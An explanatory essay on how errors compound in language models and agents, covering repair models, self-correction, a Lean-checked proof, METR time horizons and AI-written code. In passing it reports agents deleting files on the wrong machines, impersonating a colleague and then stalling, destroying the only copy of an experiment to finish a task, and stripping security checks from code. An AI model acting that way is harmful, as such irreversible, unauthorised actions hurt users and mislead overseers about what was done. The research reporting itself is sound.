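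Majumdar derives a decline at least as fast as LeCun's, and faster when errors lead to more errors, but his theory does not settle the matter. The July 2026 version, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, assumes the disputed premise that adding tokens never brings a wrong text closer to a right one. The June version assumes that the chance of an error per step is *at most* some number ε and concludes that failure becomes nearly certain. That conclusion does not follow, because a model that never made an error would also meet the condition. The chance would have to be *at least* ε.

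A more realistic formula accounts for the model repairing some of its errors. Suppose e is 1% per step, and the model immediately repairs nine errors in ten but never repairs the tenth. The chance of a permanent error is 0.1% per step, and the length at which half of runs have no permanent error rises from 69 steps to 693. The curve has the same shape as LeCun's but falls a tenth as fast.

If the model can repair every error, the shape changes too. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a run that is on track goes off with probability e, and a run that is off track returns with probability r. Let x be the share of runs that are off track. The share stops changing when as many runs leave the track as return to it:

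e(1 − x) = rx, so x = e/(e + r)

With e = 1% and r = 20%, x is 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. It gets close to that level within 20 steps and stays there, however long the run is.

| Steps | On track if no error can be repaired | On track if one error in ten is permanent | On track if every error has a 20% chance of repair per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 95% |
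| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% | 95% |

Even a small share of permanent errors eventually dominates. The last column also shows only a run's state at a given moment. The chance that the run has *never* gone wrong still falls as LeCun's formula predicts. This matters a great deal for an agent that can delete files or send money, though not for a calculation that ends with the right number. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, removed working files from the wrong computers and acknowledged the problem afterwards.

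Errors also have to be corrected faster than they cause new ones. Suppose that each uncorrected error causes new ones at a rate of d per step and has a probability r of being corrected at each step. It lasts 1/r steps on average, so it causes d/r others, which is the amplification factor, m. With d = 5% and r = 20%, m is 0.25 and compounding adds a third to the total number of errors. If r drops to 5%, m reaches 1 and the expected number of errors grows without limit. A model can therefore become unstable because it corrects old errors more slowly, even if it makes fresh ones at the same rate as before.

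Miranda proposes comparing the two kinds of curve with the success rates of real systems at different lengths, but reports no results in the post. Other researchers have since measured how agents' errors grow over long tasks.

### When models can correct themselves

In 2023 models often made their answers worse by reviewing them. For *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (ICLR 2024), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to solve problems, look for mistakes in their answers and try again. GPT-4 got 95.5% of a set of grade-school math problems right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89% after a second. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, the score rose to 97.5%.

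A little arithmetic shows why review is hard for a good model. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and a the share of right answers that it spoils. The review helps only if

b(1 − p) > ap

At p = 95.5%, there are about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so a review that corrected every wrong answer would still do no good if it spoiled one right answer in 21. When the answer key brought a, the share of right answers spoiled, down to zero, the same model with the same ability to find solutions gained from a second try.

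Newer models are much better at recovering from their own mistakes, largely because training has changed. Razied argued in 2023 that teaching a model to recover would take a vast collection of its own mistakes, each followed by a correction, and that such a collection would probably never exist. Reinforcement learning produces something close to it automatically. The model makes many attempts at a problem, including some in which it goes wrong and turns back, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model began to re-examine its earlier steps during this kind of training, although nobody had written examples showing it how. Its score on a difficult high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

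Models have also become less likely to change right answers to wrong ones. Queen and Zou found that some weaknesses had nearly disappeared by September 2026, including giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Resisting a mistaken objection is a slightly different skill from reviewing one's own work without prompting, but both require a model to keep a right answer despite doubt.

Another method is to ask the same model several times and take the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which this raised accuracy on grade-school math by 17.9 percentage points. They take the gain as evidence against LeCun's formula, but voting can raise accuracy even if the formula holds for every attempt. If 40% of attempts reach the right number and the other 60% scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the right number will easily be the most common. Voting fails when the model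 lacks a fact and makes the same mistake each time, and it is hard to apply when the answers are essays or business plans.

These results suggest that a model corrects itself well when something in the problem reveals the mistake, such as two calculations that disagree. It is much less likely to correct a wrongly recalled date or a misreading of a document.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

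A checker that tests every step removes most of this difficulty. Suppose a model has to complete 1,000 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If a checker can test only the finished work and the model starts again after each failure, the model will need about 23,000 attempts at the whole task on average. If the checker tests each step as the model writes it, and the model rewrites only the steps that fail, the model will need about 1,010 steps in all, and the work will grow in proportion to the length of the task.

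The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the axioms. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error and nobody could repair the errors, then under LeCun's formula, the whole proof would have about one chance in 24 million of being right.

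The proof was correct. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Lean's own checker had gone through all 175,187 modules, or separate files, without rejecting any. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the tests, but the results came from ordinary programs that other people could run. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Dozens of their members had compiled the code. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, had accepted it, so a bug in one checker was very unlikely to explain the result.

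A checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so somebody still has to make sure that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in the library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof ended with that exact statement. People therefore had to judge only a few lines instead of 17 million.

The checker also accepts steps that are valid but unnecessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the proof "is unnecessary in the end". Five days after the first version, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, shorter by a factor of more than 200. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer. The checker had kept errors out of the long version but did not show that a much shorter proof existed.

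Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that Claude could not have reached it without months of guidance from a gifted mathematician. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof therefore shows what a person, a model and an exact checker can do together, and is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. It does refute the idea that a system built on next-token prediction must go wrong in a very long argument.

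### Work without an exact checker

People disagree about how far this success extends beyond mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Most work has no test as strict as Lean's. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

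METR's updated tests provide some support. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, but their abilities on coding and other checkable tasks were still growing exponentially.

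In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, which tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges and 50% for a coin toss. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

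The August score may have been partly luck, so these results don't establish that newer models have worse judgement. Agreement of 60% is about 55 pairs out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The best of several random guessers would do so more often. But no scores well above 60% had appeared by November, and they should have if a year of rapid progress in mathematics had carried over to research judgement.

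Poor judgement matters for compounding because it lowers r. A false step in a Lean proof fails within seconds, but a badly chosen research project may look sound for months, and everything the agent does in the meantime builds on that choice. If errors still arise at 1% of steps but the chance of noticing one is only 2.5% per step, then under the two-state formula the agent is off track 29% of the time instead of 5%. A model that can't tell which of two proposals is better can't fix this by reviewing its own choice, because it may abandon a good project as easily as a bad one.

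Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify, and cites rapid progress on a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He accepts that research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. METR's finding that models grade philosophical arguments worse than people do is compatible with Todd's claim, because it concerns the models' current level rather than their rate of improvement.

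Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, and Majumdar's classification of tasks partly supports him. Majumdar divides tasks into three categories. The first is work that the instructions fully determine, such as a formal proof. The second is work that would have a definite answer if the model had more information, such as a medical diagnosis. More tests can settle many diagnoses, and a search can settle many factual questions, so the right tools can provide something like a checker. The third is work such as poetry and open-ended advice, where competent judges may disagree even with all the facts. Research proposals seem to belong partly in the second category and partly in the third, because people can eventually learn whether an experiment worked, but not always whether it was the best one to run.

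### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has changed his mind about some of what language models can do. His Harvard slides listed reasoning, planning, math and tool use among the things they were not good for. In 2026 he told an interviewer that they work very well for code and mathematics, because much of the reasoning in those fields is symbol manipulation (Annelies Gamble, *AI for the Real World*). But he called written reasoning "a very, very inefficient way" of getting a token predictor to approach real reasoning. Gamble's firm is an investor in AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta.

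He now relies less on the formula than on the claim that language models do not understand the physical world. In an April lecture, he said that almost no current agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). In October he repeated that the method suits predictable sequences such as code, while most real-world information is far harder to predict (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). A month later he still argued that a system trained only on text will never reach human-level intelligence (IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026)).

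AMI Labs is building world models, which predict how an action will change a situation. A planner can then test actions in the model before taking them. This addresses a weakness in the argument from repair, because an agent that deletes a file cannot restore it just by noticing the mistake.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, debated LeCun on whether a new design is necessary. Brown pointed to models solving Olympiad problems that were not in their training data and saw no sign that progress from more data and computing power was running out (The Decoder). Sawtell-Rickson objects that a world model will make errors too. LeCun's slides show the same model predicting one step after another, so a small mistake in the first prediction would affect the tenth. Planning at several levels, which the slides also describe, is one possible answer. Someone travelling from New York to Paris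 first decides to go to the airport and only later how to get a taxi, so the long-range plan has few steps that can go wrong. This is close to Arbuzov and colleagues' point that reliability depends on the number of key decisions. It doesn't require abandoning language models, because they can also write an outline before the details.

LeCun attributes the success in code and mathematics to the fact that both fields consist of symbols, but it could also be because both have strict checkers that are easy to run. Physical tasks with an automatic test, such as a robot stacking blocks in a simulator, could help separate the two explanations. If language models learn those tasks as quickly as they learned to code, the checkers probably mattered more than the symbols.

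## What measurements of long tasks show

In a controlled test, researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers to see whether errors compound during a task. The planted mistakes caused more mistakes, but the effect disappeared when the model reasoned before each answer. Researchers have also labelled the steps of thousands of real agent runs to see where mistakes occur. Mistakes in these runs come in clusters, but the bigger problem is that one early mistake often ruins a task even if few others follow.

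### Keeping a running total

An agent that books a bad flight may have planned its search poorly, known too little about baggage rules, or misread a price. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) wanted to test only whether models can carry out a plan, so they used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If they named "river" (14) and then "chair" (−30), the right answers were 14 and then −16.

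All but the two smallest of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

The figure of 69 comes from LeCun's formula, which can be rearranged to give the number of steps, H, that a model completes with probability s when its accuracy per step is p:

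H = ln(s)/ln(p).

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 50% to 90% adds fewer than six steps to the length of task it can complete half the time, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600. The second gain would barely show on a benchmark of short questions, which is why Sinha and colleagues call the apparent slowdown in AI progress an illusion. In their test, larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones that were almost as accurate on the first turn.

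### When a model can see its own mistakes

The formula assumes that p stays the same, but the models became less accurate in later turns. The growing length of the conversation might have reduced their accuracy, or they might have been imitating their own earlier errors. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the model added the new number correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong.

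Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Because they chose the errors themselves, a run of hard questions can't explain this further drop, which is good evidence that one error causes others. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a series of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

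Making the models bigger solved the problem of length, but errors in the history still hurt accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, and got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this decline, and kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

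One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning had taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely text. Another is that they never looked back at their earlier answers. A model that did not reason also improved when the researchers let it see only the most recent turns, which supports the second explanation. Hiding earlier turns works for keeping a running total but not for most jobs. For example, the bug that kept deleting Claude Code's old reasoning made the agent forgetful.

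Telling models to recheck their work was less useful. Gemma3 models improved at first but then filled their context windows, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not reliably add more than six numbers from the list. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 at an 80% success rate, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. Addition is an unusually easy task because a model can add the numbers in any order, but reasoning also helped greatly with multiplying matrices (small grids of numbers), where the order matters.

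The evidence from more realistic tasks is less conclusive. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled the effect. In one example, an agent kept rewording a shopping search. An agent may do that because it is copying its earlier attempts or because it has no better approach.

### METR's time horizons

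To measure time horizons, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

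METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, close to the rate implied by the eight doublings Mollick counted between 2024 and April 2026.

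Estimates for individual models have become much less certain as the horizons have grown. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that few of the test tasks are long. According to METR (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those.

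METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a 12-hour horizon might actually be five hours or 28.

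Ordinary work may be harder for AI systems than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from general benchmark scores, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

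### From 50% success to 99%

Few customers would accept a system that fails half the time, so the length of task an agent can complete more reliably matters too. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it. Suppose an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Engineers call this a constant hazard. Success then declines like radioactive material, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. If h is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

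P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a 10-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

GPT-5's results do not fit this curve well. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes. A constant hazard would have made the 80% horizon 44 minutes. A simple way to fit both figures is to let the hazard change with length:

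P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. GPT-5's two figures give a k of about 2/3. The table shows both curves for an agent with a 10-hour horizon.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 1 minute |
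| Chance of completing a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 4% |

A falling hazard therefore improves the odds on very long tasks but makes near-perfect reliability harder to reach, because more of the failures occur on short tasks. Two figures are weak evidence of the hazard's exact shape, especially as METR read both from a curve it had already fitted. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

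A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if agents never recover from their mistakes. Suppose an agent that never recovers has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the rest. It will complete 73% of one-hour tasks and 35% of ten-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a constant hazard would predict from the one-hour result that it would complete less than 5% of the ten-hour tasks, and might wrongly attribute the difference to recovery.

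On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would have all had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Much of the apparent 50% chance of success therefore seems to reflect a mix of tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't.

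Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant hazard in results from 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. With a constant hazard and a two-hour horizon, an agent would fail about 1% of the two-minute tasks and 16% of the 30-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length again. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

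In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into bias, which stays the same from attempt to attempt, and variance, which changes. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Trying again can help with variance if somebody can recognise the good attempt, but it doesn't help with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

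### How mistakes cluster in real runs

Finding out what happens inside a run requires labelling its steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs by agents based on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. The agents repaired software, operated computers through a command line, or analysed biological data. In the software and command-line runs, human-checked labels marked every step as right or wrong.

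In software work, the error rate was 3.0% for steps that followed a correct step and 40.4% for steps that followed a wrong one, roughly 14 times as high. In computer use, the rate rose from 5.3% to 58.1%, roughly 11 times as high.

These ratios do not prove that one mistake causes another, because the researchers did not introduce the errors deliberately. Suppose that 90% of an agent's steps are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 10% come in hard stretches, with an error rate of 50%. Even if no error caused another, a step would be wrong about 43% of the time after a wrong step and 4% of the time after a right one, a ratio of almost 12.

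For more direct evidence, Rahman and colleagues used a language model to classify each mistake in the failed runs as new or as the result of an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Invalid commands and repeated actions mostly resulted from earlier mistakes, while faulty reasoning and false assumptions about the available tools were mostly new.

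These shares give a rough estimate of the amplification factor, m, by the method engineers use for power lines. If earlier mistakes cause 61% of all mistakes, the average mistake causes 0.61 more, and each fresh mistake leads to about 2.6, counting itself. The share in the first third of the run gives a lower m of 0.42, but early in a run there are few previous mistakes to cause new ones. The estimate is probably too high for agents in general, because it leaves out successful runs. Two language models also agreed only moderately on the judgement that the estimate depends on.

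An m of about 0.6 is roughly twice the figure for power lines. It is still well below 1, so mistakes within a run do not usually multiply without limit. After a wrong step, an agent's next step was right 60% of the time in software work and 42% of the time in computer use. In the two-state model of repair, these rates would keep an agent on track about 95% and 89% of the time, respectively.

Yet agents failed the task in 69.5% of the runs in which they made at least one mistake. Agents could return to correct steps and still fail partly because annotators judged each step by what the agent could have known at the time. An agent that had built on a false assumption could take many sensible steps towards the wrong result without repairing the damage. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked right.

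### How long runs go wrong

In one run from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate how a run can fail without any single familiar error.

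They also cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. The decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Every model had runs that derailed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. Sinha and colleagues' running total also consisted of simple steps, so a model can fail a long task even when every step is easy.

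When agents have to make their own plans, planning becomes a large part of the problem. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps or combining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so that an agent's wasted steps would not make an easy task look long. As tasks got longer, planning and memory errors accounted for a larger share of failures. A typical memory error is forgetting a restriction the user mentioned at the start.

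The number of steps an agent could manage also varied greatly between settings. Some agents controlling a simulated robot failed once a task had three steps in a row, while web agents could handle far more. Per-step accuracy measured in one setting therefore can't be used in the formula for another.

Part of the difficulty may lie outside the model. Chen, Wang and Qu (*The Horizon Gap*, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that the limit is often the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and manages its tools and memory. The same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness. Rahman and colleagues found similar failures in all four harnesses they examined, and attributed the differences between harnesses to the tasks. But the harnesses had not all run the same tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks. Chen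 and colleagues list how much the model and the harness each matter as an open question.

### How often agents recover

The most direct count of repairs comes from a small model, Qwen3-8B. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) ran it on two benchmarks of tasks that require tools, and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identify the wrong steps and decide whether the agent later repaired them. About 84% of the runs contained an error. The agent repaired 19% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every wrong step in 14% of the runs that contained an error.

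This 19% is the share of wrong steps that the agent repaired at any point in the task. That is much worse than a 20% chance of repair at every step, which would eventually correct nearly all errors. If 81% of errors are permanent, repair lets an agent finish tasks that are less than a quarter longer than LeCun's formula predicts.

Rahman and colleagues' study is the closest comparison for stronger models, but they counted a recovery whenever an agent made a mistake and still solved the task. A recovery could therefore mean that the agent repaired the mistake or that the mistake didn't matter.

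| Measure | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps that the agent later repaired | Qwen3-8B | 19% |
| Faulty runs in which it repaired every error | Qwen3-8B | 14% |
| Runs that solved the task after a first mistake | Mixed, mostly larger models | 30.5% |
| The same, software work only | Mixed, mostly larger models | 72% |
| The same, computer use only | Mixed, mostly larger models | 19% |

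The two 19% results measure different things, so their match is a coincidence. The small model's rate is a poor guide to how a frontier agent will perform in software work, where most runs with a mistake still succeeded. It may be a better guide for work in which nothing alerts the agent to its errors.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between software work and computer use to feedback. The software agents failed to notice the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no equally clear signal that they had fixed it. Across all runs, agents noticed a mistake without an outside signal only about one time in seven. This supports the argument that recovery depends more on a checker than on a model's ability to review itself.

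The 72% figure may be somewhat too high, because it depends on the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes came from weak tests or solutions in the training data. An agent that left its mistake in place but passed a weak test would count as having recovered.

Successful runs still contain mistakes. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps by models ranging from a small Qwen3 to GPT-5. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, 8% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, or about one per run, compared with 48% in failed runs. Part of that gap arises because labellers also marked every step that depended on an error as wrong until the agent corrected that error.

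Agents often receive information that could lead them to repair an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a language model annotated 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents received information that contradicted the error before the final failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. When agents did act on it, they never removed the error. This last result is weak evidence about how often agents recover, because a run with a successful repair usually wouldn't have failed and so wouldn't have been in the sample.

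A separate checker can help even if the agent doesn't improve. The best general-purpose model that Rahman and colleagues tried found the first mistake in only 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. They trained a much smaller model, Scout, to find mistakes and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a computer-use benchmark, and by about two to three percentage points on software and biology tasks.

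Choosing the best attempt works only if the other attempts did no lasting harm. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs, three quarters of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, and then completed its task, so the benchmark recorded a success.

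## Errors that build up in code written by AI

A mistake in a program stays there until someone removes it, whereas an agent's misreading of a price during a shopping search usually affects only that task. Until the mistake is removed, other people and agents build on the faulty code. AI can therefore leave a company with more faults than before, even if it makes fewer mistakes per change than the company's programmers, because it makes so many more changes.

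### More changes, more defects

The number of new defects is a simple product:

defects = changes × defects per change

Suppose a programmer makes 100 changes a month and 10% of them contain a defect, while an AI tool makes 1,000 changes a month and 5% of them do. The tool's defect rate is half the programmer's, but it adds 50 defects a month while the programmer adds 10. Its rate would have to fall to 1% to match the programmer's total.

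Whether this is worse depends on what the extra changes are for. If they deliver ten times as many useful features, each feature has half as many defects as before, and a customer who uses only one feature is better off. But the people who maintain the program have to deal with all the defects, and an attacker may need only one.

Whether defects build up also depends on how many the team can repair. A team that can repair 30 a month will easily keep up with the programmer, but with the tool its backlog will grow by 20 a month, or 240 in a year. This growth does not compound.

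Errors compound in stored code when old defects cause new ones, for example when an agent copies a function that mishandles dates. As within a single task, slower repair raises the amplification factor, m. Suppose someone copies each faulty function once every ten months on average. Then m is 0.5 if programmers find and remove each fault after five months, but 2 if they take 20 months because fewer people read the code.

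### Ten rounds of revision

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) tested what happens when a model repeatedly revises its own code. They started with ten samples of C and Java code for sensitive jobs such as storing passwords and checking permissions. Automatic tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit) in them. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to improve each sample, then gave it back the result with a similar request, for ten rounds. They used four kinds of request, which produced 400 programs.

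| Request | Example | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | Support several ways of logging in | 158 | 29 |
| Efficiency | Reduce running time and memory use | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | "Make this code better" | 67 | 14 |
| Security | Find and fix security problems | 38 | 7 |

The paper's abstract reports that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. It does not give the baseline, which can't have been the original code because that had no critical vulnerabilities. The average number of vulnerabilities of all kinds rose from 2.1 per program in the earliest rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three rounds.

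In one series, GPT-4o was asked to make a memory function more efficient. In the first round it removed the checks that kept data within the memory set aside for it, and by the tenth it had written complicated code that risked overwriting other data. Requests for better security worked best, but 27% of those rounds made the code more secure on balance. In other security rounds, GPT-4o replaced standard encryption functions with its own or used outdated ciphers.

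The averages reported by Shukla and colleagues suggest that the growth in vulnerabilities slowed, although they describe it as accelerating. Vulnerabilities per program increased by about 0.7 a round between the early and middle rounds, and by about 0.4 a round between the middle and late ones. This looks more like new faults being added steadily than like existing faults causing more. The code also became more complex, and each 10% increase in complexity was associated with about 14% more vulnerabilities. Some of the new vulnerabilities may have come from the extra features that the researchers had asked for.

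The experiment had no comparison group of human programmers making the same series of changes. It also left out human review between rounds, to represent a worst case. Most companies would at least run some tests. Shukla and colleagues recommend allowing no more than three AI revisions in a row without a review.

A follow-up, *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), examined 96 chains of revisions, but it also used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Even with prompts explicitly requesting stronger security, the degradation rate was 28.6%. The paper attributes this to the model having to balance several goals in each round, such as speed, new functions and security. If security is only requested in the prompt, the model may gradually give it up, for instance by deleting code that checks a user's input.

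No one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment on the leading models of 2026. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models write secure programs more often on a single attempt, so newer models would probably add fewer vulnerabilities per round. It is unknown whether the number of vulnerabilities would still rise from round to round.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Real projects have people who review code, run tests and reject bad changes. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They identified these projects by the configuration files that Cursor users often save with their code, and matched them with 1,380 projects that had similar histories of activity but no sign of Cursor.

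The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. If warnings rose from 100 to 160 in projects with Cursor and from 100 to 123 in similar projects without it, the estimated effect of Cursor would be a 30% increase, because 160 is 30% more than 123. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. The groups had followed similar trends before one adopted Cursor, which makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

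Cursor made the projects much faster at first. In the first month they added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain had disappeared after two months, but two other changes lasted:

- Warnings from SonarQube, a program that looks for likely faults and weaknesses, were 30% higher on average.
- Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, was 42% higher.

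Most of the rise in warnings came from the projects having more code. Once He and colleagues accounted for size, Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings. This is what we would expect if more code brought more defects without each line being worse, though a warning is not always a real defect. But complexity was still about 9% higher than in projects of similar size and activity, so the code itself seems to have been harder to follow.

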